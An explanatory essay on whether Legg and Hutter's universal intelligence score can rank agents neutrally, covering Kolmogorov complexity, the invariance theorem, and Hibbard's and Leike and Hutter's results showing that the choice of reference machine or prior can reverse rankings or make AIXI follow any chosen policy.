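# Can intelligence be measured without favouring some tasks? Reference-machine dependence and no-free-lunch objections

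## How a single score for any agent is defined

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence that gives a single number to any system that can act and receive feedback, such as a person, a rat or a computer program. Researchers dispute whether such a number can be neutral, because whether one system is more intelligent than another seems to depend on the task. For example, a chess program may beat every human at chess but be useless for everything else. To say whether the program or the human is more intelligent, we seem to have to decide first how much chess counts.

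Designers of human intelligence tests decide which tasks count by choosing the questions. The psychologist David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard, thought that earlier ones relied too heavily on verbal skill and put deaf people, among others, at a disadvantage, so he added non-verbal problems. The choice is harder when the test-takers are not all human. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, and mental arithmetic, once considered a hallmark of intelligence, is trivial for a machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition that would not depend on any species or culture. They drew on a collection of psychologists' definitions to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

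### Agents, environments and rewards

The format comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step, an agent picks an action, and an environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. An agent (or policy) is a rule for picking the next action based on everything observed so far, possibly with some randomness. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons, and the definition doesn't depend on its inner workings. The environment contains the task, since it determines what earns a reward.

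Rewards replace instructions because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or an arbitrary machine. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this method mixes up solving a task with working out what the task is.

Their example is a Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a wrong one wins nothing, and the game starts again. The player is the agent, and everything else, including the coins and whoever pays out, is the environment. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and one that guesses at random earns about 33. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two times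 in three, the best guess is 2. An agent that keeps count of the heads will discover this and switch, while one that always guesses 1 will keep earning less than it could.

An agent's score also depends on how many rounds are counted. For example, a steady agent might quickly find a way to get 0.9 a round, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 rounds before it finds a way to get the full 1.0. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 points and the steady agent has about 90. After 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then somebody has to pick the rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no free settings. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The coin game would qualify if the prize started at 50 cents and halved every round. There is still a trade-off between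 quick and slow success, but it is now set by the environments, which give rewards on many different schedules.

### Why some environments must count more than others

In the formal version, "a wide range of environments" means every environment that a computer could simulate, subject to that cap on rewards. These environments can include chance events such as coin tosses, because a program only has to give the odds, not predict the results. Legg and Hutter considered a larger class, all possible probability rules, but rejected it. Most of those rules have no finite description, so nobody could run the test on a computer, and most have little structure for an agent to learn.

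That leaves infinitely many environments, and an overall score has to combine an agent's results in all of them. An exam with ten questions can give each question a tenth of the marks, but infinitely many environments can't be weighted equally, because any equal weight above zero adds up to an infinite total and a weight of zero adds up to zero. The weights therefore have to shrink towards zero along any list of the environments, and whoever defines the measure has to choose which environments get the larger weights.

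Legg and Hutter give simpler environments larger weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Examiners mark 10 as correct because they prefer the simpler rule.

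Preferring the simpler rule can go wrong in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". Any intelligent player is saying "yes" by the 13th note, when the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward good use of Occam's razor on average rather than in every case, and they arrange this by giving simple environments more weight. Their argument concerns how a sensible agent reasons when it does not know which environment it is in. It does not establish that simple environments matter most, so someone who cares about particular complicated tasks could accept the argument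 and still want different weights.

The weights depend on the complexity of the environment itself, not on how hard it is to do well in it. A very complex environment could still be easy, for example if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

### Measuring simplicity with a reference machine

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by program length. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including a simulation of any other computer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes building one by numbering all the Turing machines and then designing a machine that takes a number and an input and does what the machine with that number would do. The Turing machines can be numbered in infinitely many ways, so there are infinitely many universal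 machines. Program length depends on which one is used, much as a job that takes one line in one general-purpose programming language may take fifty in another, although both languages can express the same things. Measuring program length therefore requires choosing one universal machine, called the reference machine, and using it throughout.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. A long string of random digits almost always has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. For an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, a result known as the invariance theorem. No program can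 compute K for every object. Finding ever shorter programs gives better upper bounds on K, but there is no general way to know when the shortest has been found (Hutter, 2007, *Algorithmic Information Theory*).

An environment with complexity K then gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting is called the universal prior. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular 10-bit program would also be 1 in 1,024. The halving also keeps the total finite, because Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the opening stretch of another. Halving is one of many weightings consistent with Occam's razor. Hutter notes that any steadily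 decreasing function of K would express a preference for simplicity, and gives 2^(−K) as an example.

### The formula

With these parts in place, the universal intelligence score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards total at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in environment μ, averaged over any randomness. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. Σ adds up the weighted rewards from every environment in E. Since neither the total reward in any environment nor the sum of the weights can exceed 1, every agent scores between 0 and 1.

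*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as one member of a large family, in which any set of non-negative weights defines a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure differs from the others in its weights, which are very lopsided. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Some of the simplest environments are barely games. In one from *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), the shorter paper that preceded the full account, the agent says 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward.

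### How the score ranks some simple agents

Legg and Hutter test the formula on agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, leaving aside agents that try to fail. It gets some reward in environments that give reward whatever the agent does, but it doesn't exploit even simple patterns.

A simple learner scores higher than an agent that acts at random. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. This lets it do better than chance in almost any environment with some regularity, simple or complex.

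Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores lower than the simple learner. Its expected reward is very high in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight because chess takes many bits to describe. If the shortest program for chess were 200 bits long, for example, perfect play would add at most 2^(−200) to the score, and a single 20-bit environment would have 2^180 times as much weight. Deep Blue earns almost no reward in those small environments because it can only play chess. The result matches a common intuition about narrow systems. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to modify Deep Blue.

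Better learners score higher. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The simple learner cannot learn this because its table doesn't record its last action, but a version that remembers two rounds can. Another environment is modelled on a playground slide. Climbing earns no reward, sliding down afterwards earns a large one, and resting at the bottom earns a small one every round. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, but one that looks only one step ahead mostly stays at the bottom.

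Legg and Hutter argue for these rankings rather than calculate them, since nobody can compute K exactly. They say that for more complicated agents it is usually hard to prove which scores higher. They do not know where a human would rank, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well against one, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. Deep Blue's low rank also depends on the shortest program for chess being long, and its length depends on the reference machine.

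### AIXI and Solomonoff induction

The formula grew out of earlier work on ideal prediction and ideal action. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts what comes next in a sequence by using a weighted mixture of all programs. It gives shorter programs more weight and shifts weight towards programs that have predicted well so far. According to Sterkenburg, its main attraction is that its predictions converge on the right ones for every sequence a computer could generate, and its main drawback is that no computer can carry it out.

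AIXI extends the idea from predicting to acting. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines it as an agent that considers every computable environment possible, weights each by the universal prior, updates the weights as evidence arrives, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is also uncomputable. For a given reference machine, it has the highest possible universal intelligence score, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI.

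Both ideas remain in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score to give the terms "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" some grounding, but does not apply it literally. It also repeats the old question "But on what tasks?" when discussing superintelligence.

### Two objections

Two objections to the score would stand even if someone could compute it. First, the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a suitable choice lets any single environment determine an agent's score almost completely. Second, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any learner that beats chance in some environments must do worse than chance in others, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Understanding Generalization Requires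 Universal Induction*. A ranking of learners therefore seems to presuppose a view about which environments count.

Defenders of a single neutral scale reply that program length is as impartial a measure as anyone could want, and that sensible reference machines will give largely similar results. Critics answer that a score is meaningless until someone specifies the reference machine. Others take the no-free-lunch theorems to rule out general intelligence altogether, or at least any measure of it that makes no assumptions about the world. A more practical camp would give up on neutrality and openly choose tasks that people care about. These groups disagree partly about mathematics, such as whether some reference machine is privileged and whether a measure can do without weights, and partly about facts, namely how much scores change in practice with the machine and whether humans are as general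 as they tend to assume.

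## The case for one neutral scale

Legg and Hutter begin their case for neutrality with human intelligence tests, whose designers have never fully removed cultural bias. When Lewis Terman brought Alfred Binet's French test to the United States, he had to revise it because the age norms for French children did not fit American children. John Raven later tried to make testing more culture-neutral. In his progressive matrices, the test-taker picks the shape that best continues a short series, which takes no vocabulary and little knowledge. But Raven still chose to test the ability to find patterns in shapes, and another designer could reasonably have emphasised vocabulary or logical puzzles. Legg and Hutter suspect that nobody can compare people from different cultures in a truly objective way, because cultures value different abilities.

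They therefore based their own measure on computation. In the 1930s Alonzo Church defined computation using a notation for functions, and Alan Turing defined it using a machine with a tape. The two definitions looked nothing alike but turned out to cover exactly the same problems, as does every general model proposed since. Even a quantum computer, which is faster at some tasks, can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute with enough time. Engineers on another planet would presumably run into the same limit, whereas a vocabulary test depends on knowing a particular human language.

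The range of computable environments is also very broad. Legg and Hutter know of no law of physics that a computer could not simulate in principle, so this range seems to include anything an agent could meet. If someone discovered an uncomputable process, Legg and Hutter would expect to rebuild the measure on a wider model of computation. This breadth makes it hard to object that the measure leaves out the tasks at which some species or culture excels.

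However, the equal power of all these models determines which environments count but not how much each one counts, because the weights depend on program lengths, which differ from one machine to another. The main reason to think that these differences are harmless is the invariance theorem.

### The invariance theorem

Take any two universal machines, U and V. According to the theorem, there is a fixed number of bits, c, such that for every object x

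|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Here K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on U, and K_V(x) is the same for V. The number c depends on the two machines but not on x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes one machine imitate another. Let p be the shortest program for x on U. Since V is universal, it has some program q that makes it imitate U. If we feed V the program q followed by p, V imitates U running p and prints x. This combined program is as long as q and p together, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of q. The same argument works in the other direction, with a program r that makes U imitate V. We can take c to be the length of the longer of q and r. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) gives essentially this proof but takes c to be the sum of the two lengths, which is valid but looser.

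*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with the programming languages LISP and Python. If someone can write a Python interpreter in LISP in 100,000 bits, then describing any object in LISP takes at most 100,000 bits more than describing it in Python, whether the object is a row of zeros or an encyclopaedia.

The same notes add that the proof assumes V will accept q followed by p unchanged, which some universal machines won't do. For example, a machine might read each program as a number and require the user to enter that many 1s. It could still run every program, but a 20-bit program might take about a million symbols to enter, and the extra length would grow with the program instead of staying fixed. The theorem therefore applies to universal machines that can run another machine's programs with only a fixed increase in length.

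*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, thought c would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, between "reasonable" machines. If so, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is very nearly a definite number, since a few hundred bits hardly matter in a long novel. But this rests on a supposition about which machines are reasonable, which Kolmogorov did not prove. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that, in general, c is as large as the code for an interpreter between the two machines.

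The order in which we choose the machines and the sequence also matters. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per symbol converge. If we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the gap between the two complexities can be any size. For example, an engineer could build a machine that already contains the sequence and prints it in response to a very short command. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, although it is negligible for very long ones.

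### Why prediction survives a change of machine

The theorem works very well for prediction. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, so that Solomonoff induction gives this program a starting weight of 2^(−100). At each step, the predictor looks at all the programs that have matched the sequence so far and guesses the next bit that carries more of their weight. Each wrong guess eliminates the programs that predicted it, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after 101 wrong guesses it would be at most 2^(−101). That is less than the weight of the correct program, which is never eliminated. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

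Now suppose we switch to a reference machine on which the shortest program for the same sequence takes 150 bits. The limit on wrong guesses rises from 100 to 150. In a sequence of a trillion bits, 50 more mistakes make almost no difference.

Researchers have proved several versions of this guarantee. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, derives a limit of about 1.4 errors per bit of program from a more general result that also covers partly random sequences. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that the probabilities the predictor gives to the wrong bit at each step add up, over the whole sequence, to at most about 0.69 per bit of the description, plus a constant.

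A predictor can learn the odds of a random source, such as a biased coin, even though it can't predict every toss. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents Solomonoff's result for this case. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over the sequences the source might produce, add up to a finite total. This total is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the complexity of the source.

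Sterkenburg also proves a guarantee that holds for any sequence, whatever its source. It uses the log loss, which is higher the less probability a predictor gave to what happened. The total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of any single predictor in it by at most a fixed amount, which is K bits if that predictor has a weight of 2^(−K). Changing the machine can raise this amount by at most c.

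These results limit the number of mistakes but not when they happen. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the limit arbitrarily large. Leike notes that, as a result, no guarantee for a finite stretch of time holds on every machine. Solomonoff induction still succeeds in the long run, even on a terrible machine.

Results like these explain why theorists have worried so little about the reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes their usual view that the choice is largely insignificant because their theorems hold for every universal machine. That reasoning is sound for the theorems, but it would extend to intelligence scores only if the ranking of agents also stayed the same on every machine.

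### How five bits can reverse a ranking

Legg and Hutter argue that basing their measure on computation frees it from any particular culture or species, but they then write, "Unfortunately, we have not entirely removed the problem." They concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

A small example shows how. Imagine two environments in which the agent can only choose "up" or "down". The first pays for "up" and the second pays for "down". Both pay 1/2 for the right choice in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the most an agent can earn is 1. Agent A always chooses "up", so it earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. Agent B always chooses "down" and does the opposite. Neither environment is simpler in any obvious sense, so the designer of a reference machine could give either one the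 shorter program. Suppose that two designers made opposite choices:

| Environment | Bits on machine U | Weight on U | Bits on machine V | Weight on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for "up" | 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1/256 |
| Pays for "down" | 8 | 1/256 | 3 | 1/8 |

If we ignore all other environments, each agent's score is the weight of the environment in which it succeeds. Agent A leads by 32 to 1 on machine U but trails by 1 to 32 on machine V. Yet each environment's complexity differs by only 5 bits between the two machines, which would mean at most five more mistakes for a predictor.

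The ratio between the agents changed by a factor of 1,024 because complexity appears in the exponent of the weight. A difference of c bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^c, so 5 bits change it by a factor of 32. One weight rose by that factor and the other fell by it, which changed the ratio by 32 × 32.

The theorem still implies that if two machines differ by at most c bits, an agent's score on one is at least 2^(−c) times its score on the other. For 10 bits, an agent that scores 0.5 on one machine scores at least about 0.0005 on the other. For 200 bits, which is in the range Kolmogorov found reassuring, the guaranteed minimum is about 3 × 10^(−61). That guarantee is practically worthless, since every score lies between 0 and 1 anyway. A constant of 200 bits is small compared with the complexity of a novel, but almost all of a universal intelligence score comes from environments with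 a complexity below 100 bits.

Prediction also differs from scoring in that a predictor starts with weights that depend on the reference machine but revises them as each new bit arrives, so a bad starting point does limited damage. In the universal intelligence score, the reference machine fixes the weights. Testing does not change them, because they are part of the score's definition rather than guesses about the world.

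An agent that uses such weights to choose its actions may not recover from a bad start either. A predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took and may never try the better one. This is part of the background to Leike's conclusion that "For AIXI, there can be no invariance theorem".

### Legg and Hutter's three defences

Legg and Hutter give three reasons to think that the choice of machine will matter less than an example like this suggests. One is that we could use only simple reference machines. They suggest limiting the number of internal states and tape symbols, which would exclude machines whose rules store many favoured environments. Only finitely many machines fall within any such limit, so a single value of c covers every pair of those to which the invariance theorem applies.

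This would rule out the most blatant manipulation, but it does not make the largest c small, and 5 bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B. Counting states and symbols is only one way to measure a machine's simplicity. Legg and Hutter mention an attempt to identify the simplest universal machines mathematically, but acknowledge that nobody had found an elegant solution.

Hutter has since stopped looking for absolute simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, accept that simplicity depends on the language of description, and that the supposed constants become large when Solomonoff induction competes with specialised methods that use background information. They propose measuring program length relative to all the information a learner already has. That may well be a better theory of learning, but it gives up a single standard of simplicity for everyone.

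Legg and Hutter also expect the choice between simple machines to have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents, which can cope with many kinds of environment. The two-environment example partly supports them. We can replace A and B with two agents that can learn. One starts with "up" and the other with "down", and each switches permanently if its first choice earns nothing. Each earns 1 in the environment that suits it and 1/2 in the other, because it loses only the first round. On machine U, the agent that starts with "up" scores about 0.127 and the other about 0.066. The ratio between the two scores has fallen from 32 to about 1.9 because both agents can correct a mistake.

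But the order still reverses on machine V. Learning makes the scores less sensitive to the choice of machine, but it may leave the ranking just as sensitive. This matters most when two agents are almost equally capable, because even a minor effect could decide which comes first. Learning also takes time. If both environments gave all their reward in the first round, no agent could do well in both, however intelligent it was, because it would have to choose before it could learn which environment it was in.

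The last defence is that the ranking of the simple example agents was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine". These agents range from one that acts at random, to a learner with a table of past results, to versions with more memory and foresight. The idea is sound. If one agent earns at least as much as another in every environment, and more in at least one, it scores higher on every reference machine, because every environment has a positive weight. For example, an agent that earns 0.9 and 0.8 in two environments beats one that earns 0.7 and 0.75, whichever environment has the larger weight.

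Legg and Hutter's agents nearly fit this pattern, since each learner can exploit every regularity the previous one could, and more. But a learner that remembers two rounds has a much larger table to fill, so it can be slower to learn in an environment where one round of memory is enough. One could also construct an environment that rewards an agent only for departing from what a particular learner would do, and a random agent would outscore that learner there. The ranking holds only if the reference machine doesn't give too much weight to environments like these. Most simple machines probably meet this condition, but the word "natural" in Legg and Hutter's claim assumes it.

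The limits on description length and prediction error are theorems. Another theorem shows that an agent which never does worse than another, and sometimes does better, scores higher on every machine. Legg and Hutter defend the ranking without proof. They propose simple machines as one approach to the problem and "expect" the choice of machine to have a minor effect on capable agents, but they don't prove that the simple agents keep their order when the machine changes.

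## The case that the score depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter expected the ranking of agents to stay much the same on any reasonable reference machine. In his 2009 paper *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard proved that the ranking can change completely if any universal machine can be the reference machine.

### A machine built around one environment

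Hibbard showed that for any environment, however complicated, someone could build a universal machine on which an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does in that environment. Call the environment μ, and let ε be a margin as small as we like. On the right machine, every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

In words, the score is half the agent's reward in μ, plus less than ε from everything else.

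Hibbard proves this by modifying an ordinary universal machine so that it first checks the opening bits of each program. If the program is just "1", the new machine runs μ. If the program begins with a long enough row of 0s, the new machine strips them off and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. With any other opening, it runs forever and produces nothing. For a margin of 0.001, eleven 0s are enough.

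The new machine is universal, because it can run any program that the ordinary machine can, once eleven 0s are added to the front of the program. But the shortest program for μ is now 1 bit long, so μ has a weight of 1/2. The shortest programs for all other environments are now 11 bits longer, which divides their weights by 2,048. Those weights added up to at most 1 before, so now they add up to less than 0.0005.

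In Legg and Hutter's examples, Deep Blue ranked below a simple table-based learner because chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight. But if μ is chess, then chess is the simplest environment on this machine. Deep Blue scores nearly 0.5, about as high as any agent can get, while the table-based learner would lose almost every game and score close to 0. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which allows description lengths on two machines to differ by any fixed number of bits.

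Legg and Hutter had mentioned limiting the complexity of the reference machine. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) argues that an unbiased score requires some constraint on the machine. The proof supports this but doesn't establish which constraint would be enough. Hibbard also proved a no-free-lunch result for environments with finitely many states, and suggested basing the machine on an ordinary programming language with numbers built in. Numerical variables describe much of the physical world, so this choice, though it may be sensible, would favour environments like ours.

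Hibbard made two other objections, which apply to ordinary machines as well. First, on any machine, a finite number of environments determine almost all of the score, so a few lucky early moves in simple environments can count for more than skill in a great many hard ones. Second, Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, but the score uses programs as questions. Longer programs tend to make harder questions, and an examiner might want to give those more marks. In an extended version of the paper, Hibbard (2008) concedes that marks can't keep rising with program length when there are infinitely many environments.

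### Mixing a new environment into the prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) took the argument much further and applied it to AIXI, which Hutter had invented. They describe their results as "entirely negative".

Their version of the score differs slightly from the original. Each environment gives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the same discounting schedule turns the rewards in every environment into a total between 0 and 1. They also use "universal prior" broadly, to mean any set of weights that a computer can approximate from below, that are positive for every computable environment, and that add up to at most 1. The usual weights, 2^(−K), are one example.

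Choosing such a prior amounts to choosing a reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a proof that, for prediction, choosing weights and choosing universal machines give exactly the same set of mixtures. This match depends on counting every program for an environment, not just the shortest. In Hibbard's construction, no environment could have a weight above 1/2, because its shortest program must be at least 1 bit long. The weight can be higher if it is instead the probability that random coin tosses produce any program for the environment. For example, a machine could read the first ten bits of each program, run the favoured environment for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible openings, and act as an ordinary universal machine after the remaining one. The favoured environment would then have a weight of at least 0.999.

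Leike and Hutter's basic tool is a short result they call "mixing mixtures". Multiplying all the weights of any universal prior by a positive number q, then adding q′ to the weight of any one computable environment, gives another universal prior as long as q and q′ add up to at most 1.

A universal prior has to give every environment a positive weight, but its definition doesn't limit how unequal the weights can be. Multiplying the weights by a positive number q keeps them positive, so the new prior is still universal. Suppose one environment has a weight of 1/8 and another has 1/256. If we keep 1% of the old prior and give the other 99% to a third environment, the first two weights become 1/800 and 1/25,600. The first environment still counts 32 times as much as the second, but neither now has much effect on anyone's score.

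### When the first action decides everything

In Leike and Hutter's starkest example, the agent starts with two buttons. If it presses the left one first, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever ("heaven"). If it presses the right one first, it gets 0 forever ("hell"). Its later actions make no difference. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 0.999 and assign the remaining 0.001 to an ordinary universal prior.

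An agent that presses left first gets 0.999 from this environment plus 0.001 times its score on the ordinary prior, while an agent that presses right first gets only the second part. A very capable agent that scores 0.9 on the ordinary prior but presses right first would now score 0.0009. A device that only presses left might score 0.1 on the ordinary prior, but it would now score 0.9991. Every agent that makes a definite first choice scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

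The ranking is as easy to reverse here as it was with the environments that rewarded "up" and "down". Someone could give the weight of 0.999 to a mirror-image environment in which the right button leads to heaven. Intelligence doesn't help the agent, because it has to choose before it has seen anything.

Leike later corrected the example, because the gap exists only for agents that don't randomise. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first button scores about 0.5, and an agent could get any score between the lowest and highest possible by changing the odds.

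### A prior on which every agent ties

The first of Leike and Hutter's two named priors, the indifference prior, gives all agents the same score. It requires a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some fixed step do not count.

In one example, an agent lives for 100 steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The reference machine reads the first 100 bits of every program as instructions for which of the agent's actions to flip. If the seventh bit is 0, the agent's seventh action goes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine flips the action. The rest of the program is an ordinary environment, which responds to the resulting actions.

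The effect is easiest to see with a lifetime of one step. Suppose an ordinary environment rewards action 1. On the new machine, this environment has two versions. In one, the machine leaves the action unchanged, so action 1 is rewarded, and in the other it flips the action, so action 0 is rewarded. The two versions have equally long programs and therefore equal weight, so both actions have the same expected reward.

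With 100 steps, each environment has 2^100 equally weighted versions, one for every possible list of instructions. Whatever the agent does, the actions that reach the environment are like a series of fair coin tosses. Learning doesn't help, because the agent can't use how the machine garbled the first 99 actions to predict how it will garble the hundredth. AIXI therefore gets exactly the same score as an agent that repeats one action at every step. If there are more than two actions, the machine can shift each action a random number of places around a circle, and the same argument works.

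This machine is contrived. It has no programs shorter than 100 bits, and it depends on how long the agent lives. If we keep the machine but let agents live for 101 steps, the last action goes through ungarbled and the tie can break. Leike and Hutter accept that the machine is unnatural and point out that prediction has a similar weakness. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction allows one mistake for each bit of the shortest program, so if every program is longer than 100 bits, it doesn't rule out getting all of the first 100 guesses wrong.

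### A belief that the agent never tests

The dogmatic prior does more damage and doesn't require a finite lifetime. It makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy that a designer chooses.

Leike's later version of the proof is easier to follow. Suppose the agent faces a slot machine with two levers and the designer wants it always to pull the left one. The designer gives every ordinary environment a copy that behaves the same as the original as long as the agent follows this policy. Once the agent does anything else, its rewards in the copy are 0 forever. The designer then moves 99% of each original's weight to its copy. The prior is still universal because every original keeps 1% of its weight.

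Suppose that the left lever gives an average reward of 0.05 a pull and the right lever would give 0.9. After some experience of the left lever, AIXI expects about 0.05 a pull if it carries on, because the originals and their twins give the same rewards in that case. If it pulls the right lever, its prior assigns a 99% chance to never being rewarded again. Even if the other 1% brought the maximum reward of 1 every time, the expected reward from switching would be at most 0.01 a pull. AIXI therefore stays with the left lever and misses the 0.9.

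Even a million more pulls of the left lever wouldn't change AIXI's choice. Evidence shifts belief from one explanation to another only when the two predict different things, and an original and its twin predict the same rewards for every pull on the left. Only a pull on the right could distinguish them. Given its prior, staying on the left is the best choice, so AIXI is not miscalculating. Someone convinced that all wild mushrooms are deadly is in a similar position, since they never eat one and so never learn that many are harmless.

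The punishing environment has to closely copy the normal one for this to work. In an online discussion of the result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant explains that a cruder punishing environment, which gave a fixed tiny reward for obedience, would fail. AIXI would soon receive different rewards and stop believing in the threat. The participant argues that with a close copy, an agent could qualify as AIXI and still print "I am stupid" for a very long time.

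AIXI may abandon the chosen policy only if it comes to expect less than 0.01 from it, since it then has little to lose by trying something else. But the designer can make this threshold as small as they like by leaving less weight on the originals. With a small enough threshold, AIXI sticks to the policy for as many steps as the designer wants. Discounting makes later rewards count for very little, so the designer can bring AIXI's total reward in every environment as close as they like to that of the policy it copies.

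### Three consequences for AIXI and the score

Leike and Hutter's three conclusions about universal intelligence scores rely on the fact that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1. Every universal prior assigns some weight to an environment where the reward is always 1, whatever the agent does, and some to another where it is always 0. The lowest possible score under a given prior belongs to a version of AIXI that tries to minimise its reward. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring very high, because it requires the same knowledge of what produces reward.

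AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value when it is built on a different machine from the one used to score it. For any universal prior and any margin, there is a second universal prior such that AIXI built on the second scores within that margin of the minimum under the first. Leike and Hutter prove this by starting with the agent that minimises reward. No computer can run this agent, but a lookup table can store what it would do until the remaining rewards hardly count. The table is a computable policy, so it can serve as the dogma in a dogmatic prior. An AIXI with that prior follows the table, so it scores close to the minimum under the first prior, even though it has the highest possible score under its own.

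The next result keeps AIXI fixed and changes the prior used to score it. For AIXI built on any universal prior, and for any margin ε, there is another universal prior on which this AIXI scores at most ε while the best agents score at least 1 − ε. In the proof, the scoring prior gives a weight of 1 − ε to a version of the two-button environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. Leike later stated the result for any AIXI that doesn't randomise.

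Hibbard had described a similar trap in 2008. It is an environment built from a table of AIXI's behaviour over its first n steps. At each of those steps, it gives AIXI a reward of 0 and some rival a reward of 1. If most of the reward falls within those steps and the reference machine gives that environment a weight of 1/2, the rival could outscore AIXI.

The last conclusion is that, for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior gives that policy a score within the margin of the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy of doing nothing. If the designer makes "do nothing" the dogma, AIXI does almost exactly what an idle agent does. AIXI has the highest score on that prior by definition, so the idle agent's score must be almost as high.

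This puts the idle agent close to the maximum score, which could itself be well below 1. But the mixing result also lets us put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent does nothing and 0 forever once it acts. The idle agent then scores close to 1, and any agent curious enough to act early on scores close to 0. The same construction works for every computable policy, because the environment can run a copy of the policy and check whether the agent is following it.

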